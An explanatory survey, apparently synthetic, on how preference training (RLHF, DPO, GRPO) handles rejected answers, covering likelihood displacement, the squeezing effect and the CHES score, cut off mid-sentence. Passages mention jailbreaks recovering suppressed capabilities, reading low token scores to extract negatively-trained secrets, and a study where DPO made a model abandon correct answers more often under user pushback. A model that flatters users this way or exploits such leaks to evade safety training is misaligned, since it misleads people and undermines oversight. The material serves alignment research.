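# What aligned language models retain of the rejected answers they were trained against

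## How models are trained on rejected answers, and what retaining them could mean

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program that underlies chat assistants. Developers gather two answers to the same prompt, have people or another model judge which is better, and adjust the language model to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. They usually want the model to be helpful and accurate and to refuse dangerous requests. The training therefore needs bad answers too, such as faulty code, rude replies and sometimes instructions that the finished model should never give.

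A model could retain something from rejected answers in two ways. Preference training may have failed to remove something the model could already do, or it may have taught the model something new that only the rejected answers contained. Discussions often merge these two possibilities, but evidence about one settles little about the other. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how training uses rejected answers.

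### How a model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the step. The same computation can also score a text that somebody else wrote. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

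$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in $y$. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is the product, 0.01. For hundreds of tokens the product becomes too small to handle comfortably, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood, and here it is about −4.6 nats. A long response can easily score below −100 nats even when each token is an unremarkable choice. Raw scores therefore mean little, and most of the work on rejected answers compares two models' scores for the same text.

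A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on very large collections of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. Developers supply prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the log-likelihood of those answers, token by token. SFT contains no examples of what to avoid. In 2020, Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, an early way to add such examples. It applies a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$, which grows as the probability $p$ of an unwanted token approaches one. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used unlikelihood training as a baseline for a method that contrasts each unwanted token with one of the model's own likely alternatives.

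### A preference pair

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a harmless example of a rejected answer. Lambert asks GPT-4.5-Preview, an OpenAI model, for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, and the model's poem begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow". He then sends the same request without the letter condition, and the new poem begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". The training pair consists of the full prompt, the first poem as the preferred response and the second as the rejected response. The second poem's only fault is that it breaks the letter rule, which the model wasn't given when it wrote that poem.

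Most pairs come from a rater's judgement rather than from manipulating the prompt. The rater compares two answers, often on a scale of five or eight steps, and developers commonly reduce the rating to better or worse. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be correct, or both wrong. "Rejected" is therefore a relative label, and a rejected answer may share much of its content with the preferred one, as with the two goldfish poems, which both rhyme "roam" with "home".

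### Through a score, or directly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with SFT and then fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the notation of Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, adapted slightly here, the reward model $r_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$, minimizes the average over all pairs of

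$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both goldfish poems pass through the reward model at this point, and its parameters shift until the g poem scores higher.

In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses to the prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to maximize

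$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the SFT model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. The rejected goldfish poem does not appear in this expression. Its particular features can affect the language model only through the scores that the reward model gives to other texts, which is why Feng and colleagues expected PPO to expose less of the preference data than direct methods do.

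Reinforcement learning does produce negative examples, however. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Answers that score below the group's average get a negative weight, and the update makes them less likely. These answers always come from the current version of the model or a very slightly older one.

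Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Its loss is built from one quantity for each response, the log-ratio

$$\Delta_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and compares the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\Delta_\theta(y^-)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

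$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all triples of prompt, preferred response and rejected response in the dataset $\mathcal D$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, typically the SFT model. Each log-ratio $\Delta_\theta$ is the number of nats by which training has so far raised or lowered the log-probability of one response. The positive constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the two log-ratios. When $\beta$ is large, a small difference is enough to make the loss low, so training tends to keep the model closer to the reference.

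Before the first update the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)=0.5$, and the loss for any pair is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-probability of the g poem has risen by 4 nats while that of the other poem has fallen by 16. Multiplying the difference of 20 by $\beta$ gives 2; $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13. The loss would be the same if the g poem had fallen by 10 nats and the other by 30. Because the loss depends only on the difference, a preferred response can lose probability during DPO, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

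To compute the second log-ratio, the model has to process every token of the rejected poem, and the update then lowers the poem's log-likelihood. The rejected text therefore acts directly on the parameters, and lowering its likelihood does not keep its information out of them. If training makes one string far less likely but leaves similar strings alone, the parameters must somehow distinguish that string from the others. Roger (2023) notes in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* that a user who can read the model's scores might recover a secret by looking for tokens with abnormally low ones.

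### Where the rejected answers come from

How much a model could learn from rejected text depends on the text's source. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs generated by the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy responses come from other models, people or public datasets. Lambert notes that "on-policy" is often used more loosely for preference data, to mean only that the text comes from the current family of models. A larger model in that family may well write things that the model in training would not.

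A response that the model sampled itself comes from a distribution the model already had. If the SFT model wrote the rejected goldfish poem, it could already produce every phrase in it, and only the label is new information. Text from outside the model can add information beyond the label. Roger trained models against passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn at random from 26 possibilities. Such a password carries about 52 nats of information, and no amount of earlier training would help a model guess it. Self-written text can also carry new information, as in the opening example of Roger's paper, where a model that explores at random may find a real bug in its developers' code. The model wrote the exploit, but the fact that the exploit works came from the codebase, and developers who then train against the example give the model that information.

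Both kinds of data are in current use. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model trained with DPO. For the safety part of the DPO data, the developers paired two responses from the SFT model to each unsafe request. The rejected response was the model's own answer, and the preferred response was a refusal elicited with a system prompt. Any harmful text in the rejected responses was therefore text that the model could already write. The developers had also tried human-written refusals, but these were so improbable under the SFT model that training towards them led to excessive refusals and the loss of other abilities.

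*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes the opposite choice. For its reasoning models, the team paired preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size. The 200,000 prompts include nearly 12,000 on safety. The team filtered the preferred responses but not the rejected ones, reasoning that an incorrect answer may provide a useful contrast. The rejected responses probably contain few facts that would be new to the models being trained, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters, but they can contain errors and phrasings that those models would not have produced.

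Researchers have not settled which source of responses trains the better model. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) started from a Llama 2 chat model that won 12.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality. Training on its own responses, ranked by a reward model, raised the figure to 22.4%. Training on pairs in which a Gemma model always supplied the preferred answer and a Mistral model the rejected one raised it only to 13.3%. Stylistic differences between those two sources, such as the Gemma model's frequent use of emojis, also appeared in the trained model's output. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on programming and mathematics, keeping the preferred responses fixed and varying only the rejected ones. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 59.7% of test problems when all the rejected programs came from a model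 of its own size, and 63.3% when they all came from a 1-billion-parameter model. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because Huang and Goyal changed both the preferred and the rejected responses at once.

Cai and colleagues also tested what the rejected text contributes. Using gibberish of matching length as the rejected response added little beyond further training on the preferred responses. Real failed programs worked better than gibberish, even after the researchers had assigned them to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens. The rejected text therefore contains something usable, but the student became better at writing correct programs, which is different from retaining the failed ones.

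Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. An Olmo 3 model did so about 12% of the time after SFT. After DPO with Qwen3 32B's answers preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's rejected, the rate was 35%; with the labels reversed, it was 0.6%. The pairs contained no overt examples of giving way. Because the model already gave way sometimes before DPO, the training shifted an existing tendency rather than adding new content. Still, the result shows that reading a set of pairs is not enough to tell what a model will learn from them.

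### Three things that could remain

*Prior capability* is whatever the model could produce before preference training. It appears to remain if the trained model still writes the kind of text that the rejected answers exemplify, perhaps after a rephrased prompt, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) or a little further training. The control is the model from before preference training, tested with the same prompts and the same effort. In the goldfish case, dropping the condition about the letter g is enough to test this. The trained model should then write an ordinary goldfish poem, which is a capability worth keeping.

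The same observation looks more alarming when the text is harmful, but it is no stronger as evidence. Roger argues that jailbreaks of ChatGPT mostly extract material that was never very unlikely under the pretrained model. The jailbreaks get around what fine-tuning taught. Getting harmful text from a model shows only that a capability from before fine-tuning survived, not that the model is drawing on the rejected examples.

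*Newly learned content* is information that the model could have got only from rejected responses, which Roger calls negative knowledge. It must be absent from pretraining, from SFT, and from the preferred responses, which often serve as SFT examples too. If a model rhymes "roam" with "home" after training on the goldfish pair, that isn't evidence of newly learned content, because both poems use the rhyme. Suppose instead that the rejected poem had given the fish an invented registration number. If the trained model then supplied that number in reply to some other prompt, or just gave it a higher probability than chance, it would have learned the number from a text that training had only made less likely.

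The control is a never-exposed model, which goes through the same training on the same data, except that the number is missing or replaced with a different one. Any advantage of the exposed model beyond the ordinary variation between training runs must then come from the rejected text. Because Roger used random passwords, he could calculate the never-exposed score without training a second model. A model with no memory of a password can do no better on average than $\log(1/26)$, or −3.26 nats per token, and Roger used a set of fresh random passwords to check that the measurement was not biased upwards. For natural text, nobody can calculate how likely a model was to produce a given recipe or line of code unaided, so the second model has to be trained, which is expensive at scale. A null result also needs careful interpretation, because the model may have retained the content even if the prompts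 were too weak to bring it out.

*A statistical trace* is a measurable difference between the model's scores for rejected text from its training data and its scores for similar text that it never processed. Feng and colleagues measure it with the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which also appears in the DPO loss. Dividing by the reference model's probability corrects for some texts being more predictable than others. The ratio should be unusually high for a preferred response but unusually low for a rejected one, because DPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses.

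The reference model is not enough of a control, because DPO also changes the scores of texts outside the training set. The test also needs unseen texts that match the seen ones in topic, style and date. Otherwise, differences between the two kinds of writing will look like memory. Zhang and colleagues set aside 250 examples per task before training and drew their seen examples from the rest of the same pool. They then checked that classifiers given only the texts could barely tell the two groups apart. In that setting, with training on a realistic scale, the best detection method did hardly better than chance.

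Even from a clear trace, an investigator could conclude only that developers had trained the model on the goldfish poem. The investigator must already have the poem to score it, so the score would not show whether anyone could get the model to write it.

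## Theory: where probability goes when an answer is pushed down

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps. Each step computes how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. For DPO, the formula for this update shows exactly how a rejected response affects the model.

### The gradient and its weight

For a single pair, call the scaled difference between the two log-ratios the margin:

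$$m=\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\Delta_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

The loss is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities contribute nothing to the derivative with respect to $\theta$. The chain rule gives the gradient for the pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

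Descent moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, both with weight $\sigma(-m)$. This weight is large when the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this weighting can make a language model degenerate.

Before the first update the margin is zero, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5, even one whose rejected response the model would practically never have written. In the goldfish example, where the two log-ratios had moved apart by 20 nats and the margin was 2, the weight had dropped to 0.12. The weight depends only on how far the two log-likelihoods have moved from their values under the reference model, not on how likely the responses were to begin with.

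The weight also never reaches zero. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which analyses models that process images as well as text, attributes some of the damage from DPO to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The weight on these responses shrinks, but often not enough to prevent the remaining push from doing harm.

### Only the gap counts

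Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the rejected response by 50 nats while leaving that of the preferred response unchanged. The margin is 5 and the weight $\sigma(-5)$ is about 0.007, one seventy-fifth of its starting value, so this pair has almost stopped influencing the model. Now suppose instead that the rejected response has fallen by 70 nats and the preferred one by 20. The margin, weight and loss are the same as in the first case, but the model has become nearly 500 million times less likely to write the preferred response.

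*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a prediction problem and counts how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. This standard measure of success also doesn't track absolute probability, so a model can score perfectly while both responses become less likely.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) present a lemma showing that the DPO loss does not determine the total probability of the responses that can occur in the data. If a model minimizes the loss, its probabilities for all those responses to a given prompt can be multiplied by one common factor, even a tiny one, and the remaining probability distributed over other responses in any way, and the resulting model will also minimize the loss. Safety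 training could therefore make a harmful answer that the dataset omits more likely without increasing the loss. Whether that happens depends on the starting model and on how its parameters link one response to another.

Some researchers have tried to close this gap by changing the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the fall in both responses' probabilities to DPO's implicit reward, which does not account for unseen responses, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses in each pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for conditions under which a loss in this family does not drive both probabilities towards zero.

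Even the ideal solution leaves rejected answers in place. As *Direct Preference Optimization* derives, the model that best balances reward against distance from the reference model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reference model with its answers reweighted. Any answer that the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero, however low its reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward 5 points below the preferred answer's means a relative reduction by a factor of $e^{50}$. Real training doesn't necessarily stop even there. If a pair occurs in the data once, with one label, the preferred response has won every recorded comparison, and no finite margin brings the loss for that pair to zero.

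A reduction of 50 nats multiplies the probability of a whole response by about $2\times10^{-22}$, but each token can still keep much of its probability. Over 100 tokens, the reduction averages half a nat per token, so tokens keep a geometric average of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of their former probability. If the reduction is spread evenly, a token with a probability of 0.9 falls to about 0.55 and is still the most likely choice at its position.

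The fall can also be very uneven. If the first token accounted for all 50 nats, each of the other 99 would be as likely as before, given the tokens before it. Anyone who supplied that first token could then get the rest of the answer as easily as from the model before this training. A model can therefore become far less likely to produce a complete answer while keeping almost all of its ability to continue it.

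### The squeezing effect

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the rejected response loses must go to other outputs. A gradient step generally does not divide it in proportion to the probabilities those outputs already have. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

A single choice among four outputs is enough to show this. An output's logit is the model's raw score for it before softmax, and $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$. A gradient step of size one that lowers the log-probability of output $y$ subtracts $1-p_y$ from the logit of $y$ and adds $p_i$ to the logit of every other output $i$. The most probable of the other outputs therefore gets the largest logit increase.

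Let the outputs A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and let D be the rejected one. The step raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 and lowers that of D by 0.95. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019. Dividing these by their sum, 1.544, gives the new probabilities in the third column of the table. The last two columns show the same step applied to other choices.

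| Output | Before | D rejected | A rejected | C preferred, D rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.219 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.238 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.016 |

When D is rejected, the probabilities of B and C also fall, although nothing penalized them. A gains about 0.108, and only a third of that comes from D. When A is rejected instead, the probabilities of the other three all rise.

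For a small step, a simple rule separates winners from losers. An unpenalized output $i$ rises only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$$

The sum of squares is large when the distribution has a sharp peak. In the example it is 0.435, so with D rejected the threshold is 0.385, and only A exceeds it. With A rejected, the threshold is negative and every other output gains. If all outputs are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the other outputs share the lost probability evenly.

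Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a softmax on a linear layer, the rejected output's probability always falls and that of the most likely other output always rises. They describe the rest as trends, including that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected output was already unlikely. In a toy model with 50 outputs, they penalized one with a probability of roughly $10^{-5}$. The most likely output's probability rose sharply, while even the next most likely outputs lost probability. When they penalized the most likely output instead, the next most likely outputs gained probability.

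The origin of the rejected responses therefore matters. A response that the model sampled itself tends to consist of likely tokens, as in the fourth column. One written by a person or another model is more likely to sit in what Ren and Sutherland call a valley of the distribution, as D does. Training against D may barely lower its probability, which was already very low, while raising A's considerably. This side effect is harmless if A is a refusal, but if A is a different harmful answer that the dataset does not contain, training has made that answer more likely. In both cases, squeezing amplifies something the model could already produce and adds no new content.

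Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy is to first run supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that DPO later pushes down responses that are already probable rather than improbable ones. After four passes through the data with DPO, the resulting 1.8-billion-parameter model won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline when a GPT-3.5 model judged, and 60% when a Claude model did. But this method trains the model to reproduce the rejected text before suppressing it, so the model learns any new information in that text through ordinary supervised training.

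Squeezing can also occur in reinforcement learning. Ren and Sutherland observe that the PPO loss avoids large negative pushes on very unlikely outputs, but *SPS* (2026) argues that repeated squeezing towards dominant tokens in GRPO still narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

### When the preferred answer pushes back

A DPO step also raises the preferred response, and in the simplest setting this removes the squeezing. Suppose C is preferred to D in the same context. Raising C adds 0.90 to its logit and subtracts each other output's probability from that output's logit. Pushing D down adds those probabilities back, so the net effect is that C's logit rises by one, D's falls by one, and those of A and B don't change. C's probability more than doubles, as the last column of the table shows.

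Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability during training if the model trains on one pair of single-token responses and only the layer that converts its internal state into logits can change. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain likelihood displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland analysed it. They concede the cancellation for identical contexts but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar.

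In longer responses, the contexts diverge. The two goldfish poems begin with "Golden" and "In". Both words follow the same prompt, so training pushes "Golden" up and "In" down in the same context. After that, the preferred poem's "swimmer" follows "Golden", while the rejected poem's "circles" follows "In". Training therefore pushes "circles" down in a context where the pair has no preferred word to push up.

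Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, also analyze the case where both responses use the same word at the same position. They assume that the model makes nearly the same predictions in the two contexts. Under this assumption, where the responses differ, DPO mainly moves probability between the two competing tokens, with little effect on the rest of the vocabulary. Where they share a token, whether its probability rises or falls depends on which response is more probable overall. Once the rejected response is the less probable one, as tends to happen during training, the shared token loses probability in both contexts, so good wording in a preferred answer can become less probable because a bad answer used it too. A shared opening is an exception because its terms are identical in both log-likelihoods and cancel exactly.

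Kim and colleagues instead start from theorems about a single training step that treat each response in isolation. Under these theorems, a response gains probability if it wins more comparisons in the data than the current model implies. A response that wins every comparison should therefore always gain probability, but in practice many such responses lose it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to semantic correlation, in which an update for one response also changes the probability of others with related meanings. Any account of displacement therefore has to describe how training on one text affects another.

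### How training on one text changes another

Ren and Sutherland offer a general framework for this. Let $x_u$ be the input on which the model trains, $y_u$ the target output, and $x_o$ any other input whose predictions somebody wants to observe. For a single output token, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities at $x_o$ by

$$\log\pi^{t+1}(\cdot\mid x_o)-\log\pi^{t}(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A^t(x_o)\,\mathcal K^t(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal G^t(x_u,y_u)$$

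with an error on the order of $\eta^2$. The left side is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the product on the right is easiest to read from right to left.

$\mathcal G$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at the training input $x_u$. In supervised fine-tuning it equals the model's predicted distribution minus the target, so it is large where the model is badly wrong and shrinks as the model learns. $\mathcal K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how this gradient affects the logits at the other input, $x_o$. It is the product of the logits' parameter gradients at $x_o$ and $x_u$, and it measures how far the two inputs' logits depend on the same parameters in the same way. If $\mathcal K$ is close to zero, training on $x_u$ barely changes the predictions at $x_o$. $\mathcal A$ depends only on the current predictions at $x_o$ and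 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, given that probabilities must sum to one.

The introductory example uses images of handwritten digits. Training a small network on a picture of a 4 makes it more likely to predict "4" for other pictures of a 4. It also becomes somewhat more likely to predict "4" for pictures of a 9, because it represents the two digits similarly. Its predictions for pictures of dissimilar digits hardly change.

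For language, the input includes the prompt and all the preceding tokens, and the contributions of all the tokens in the training response add up. DPO has one such sum for each response in the pair, with opposite signs. The corresponding terms are

$$\mathcal G^{\pm}=\beta\,(1-a)\,\big(\pi_\theta-y^{\pm}\big)$$

Here $y^{\pm}$ is the actual token of the preferred or rejected response, and $1-a$ is the weight $\sigma(-m)$ from the DPO gradient. The preferred and rejected responses each affect the observed text through a separate kernel. Their influences partly cancel when the kernels are similar. When the kernels differ, the probability of a text close to the rejected response can fall while that of a text close to the preferred response rises.

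The four-output example is a special case because the observed and training inputs are the same and $\mathcal K$ multiplies every logit change by the same number. In real models, the kernel also spreads updates to text that doesn't exactly match the training example. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, paraphrases of the rejected responses also became less likely, though more slowly than the originals. In their supervised fine-tuning runs, the preferred answer to one training question became more likely as an answer to a different one, which they suggest explains some hallucinations.

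The framework assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. This is weaker than the usual requirement that the kernel stay constant, and Ren and Sutherland tested it on digit images and on language models. The analysis also assumes that the training responses are fixed in advance, so it does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO in a simplified model, with a score meant to identify harmful token updates before they happen. Even for fixed responses, the full calculation takes a lot of computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition only to the first token of the response to study why models refuse harmless requests.

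### Embeddings and the CHES score

Ren and Sutherland's kernel applies to any network but is little help in predicting which pairs of responses will cause trouble. Razin and colleagues give up some of that generality for more specific predictions. They divide the model into two parts. The first is a neural network that turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers $\mathbf h$, the hidden embedding. The second assigns each token $z$ in the vocabulary a list of the same length, $\mathbf W_z$, its token unembedding. The logit of $z$ is the inner product $\langle\mathbf W_z,\mathbf h\rangle$, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

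When a single token $y^+$ is preferred to $y^-$, the DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $\mathbf W_{y^+}-\mathbf W_{y^-}$. This changes the logit of every token $z$, in the pair or not, in proportion to $\langle\mathbf W_z,\mathbf W_{y^+}-\mathbf W_{y^-}\rangle$. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remaining direction may align only weakly with the preferred token's unembedding and much more strongly with some other token's.

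Suppose a toy model has three tokens with two-dimensional unembeddings: (9, 0) for "No", (9, 3) for "Never" and (−3, −6) for "Yes". The hidden embedding is (0.60, −0.92), which gives "No" a probability of 0.80, "Yes" 0.15 and "Never" 0.05. Training the model to favor "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along (0, −3). A step of size 0.05 lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.45, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 0.90. The unembeddings also shift, which slightly raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never".

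After the step, the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.68 and that of "Never" to 0.02, while "Yes" has risen to 0.29. The loss has improved because the ratio of "No" to "Never" has increased. But "Yes", which gained the most probability, means the opposite of both. Razin and colleagues observed the same reversal in real models trained on this pair.

Their theorem for single tokens says that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster, other things being equal, the larger this sum is:

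$$\langle\mathbf W_{y^+},\mathbf W_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle\mathbf W_z,\mathbf W_{y^+}-\mathbf W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The leading term measures the similarity between the preferred and rejected tokens. The sum measures how well the other tokens fit the direction of movement, giving more weight to likely tokens. The full formula also contains terms that raise the preferred token's probability, so similarity makes displacement more likely but does not guarantee it.

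Longer responses have a hidden embedding for every position, and the inner products between these embeddings enter the formula as well. Their coefficients depend on the model's predictions and can have either sign, but Razin and colleagues found them mostly positive across several models and datasets. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\mathbf h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}\mathbf h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\mathbf h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

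Here $\mathbf h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of $y$. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. It is zero when the two sums are identical and strongly negative when they point in unrelated directions. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. In the experiments, the score ranked training pairs correctly, while the number of differing tokens did not.

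The score is also biased towards length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products in current models, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalized version to filter data.

Other training pairs can add to the fall in a preferred token's probability. One way is by rejecting the same token in another context. According to the theory, a pair that doesn't contain the token can also lower its probability. If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on the other pair shifts probability towards that pair's preferred token. A dataset can therefore make many of its preferred answers less likely even if none of its judgements contradict each other.

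All these results assume the unconstrained features model, which treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust directly. In a real network, shared weights compute all the embeddings, so changing one also changes others. The theory also describes the direction of change at one instant, not the outcome of a complete training run, and for long responses it rarely identifies in plain terms which answers will gain probability.

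The simplification is a bigger problem for studying retention than for studying displacement. It treats the embedding of each token sequence as separate from all the others. If the rejected goldfish poem contained an invented registration number, training could change the probability of that number in another conversation only through the unembeddings. The simplified model leaves out the deeper layers, where a network might store a fact and retrieve it for a different question. The CHES score can therefore indicate that a preferred answer will lose probability, but it is not designed to detect whether the network has learned something from the rejected one.

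### What must enter the weights

A short calculation shows what any gradient method must do to push a text down. Write $g(y)$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to all the parameters, and leave the preferred response aside for the moment. With $w=\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, the rejected half of a DPO step moves the parameters by $-\eta\,w\,g(y^-)$. For a small step, the log-likelihoods of the rejected response and of some other text $z$ change by approximately

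$$-\eta\,w\,\|g(y^-)\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\eta\,w\,\langle g(z),g(y^-)\rangle$$

The probability of the rejected text falls only if $g(y^-)$ is not zero, meaning that changing some parameters would change that probability. Training then changes those parameters in a way that depends on the text's tokens, which is how information about the text can enter the weights.

The same expressions give a reason to expect a statistical trace. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if $z$ is an unseen text to which the parameters are equally sensitive, this step lowers $z$ by no more than it lowers the rejected text, and usually by less. The difference may be tiny when the two texts are alike, and later steps on other pairs may obscure it.

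A model can learn to make a rejected answer much less likely while storing little information about it. Two different texts can produce almost the same update, for instance if the probability of both falls when the model becomes less likely to begin an answer with "Sure". A refusal learned in that way could lower the log-probability of a detailed recipe by 50 nats while storing next to nothing about its ingredients. The amount stored also depends on how the rejected answer differs from the preferred one. If two goldfish poems are identical except for a registration number at the end, the terms for everything before the number cancel, and the update consists almost entirely of information about the two numbers. If the rejected poem is worse in a dozen ways, the number accounts for only part of the update.

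None of this determines whether the model can use the information. When the inner product above is positive, pushing content down in one context immediately makes it less likely in the other too. To produce the content there, the model would have to treat the new context differently from the one in which training suppressed it, perhaps because other training has taught it when suppressed text is appropriate. Neither the kernel nor the embedding theory predicts when a network will learn this distinction, though Roger's password experiments show that it sometimes does.

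## Measurements of answer likelihood during training

The DPO loss allows both responses in a pair to lose probability. According to *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, posted logs in 2023 from training runs in which the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, while tokens that appeared in neither became more likely. Several groups reported the same pattern in 2024 but explained it differently. In *Smaug*, Arka Pal and colleagues suspected that the cause was pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues pointed to limited model capacity and found that more training examples made the drop worse. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues attributed the pattern to the SFT stage before DPO.

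Pal and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DPO-Positive. In the form given by Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, with the notation adapted, its loss for one pair is

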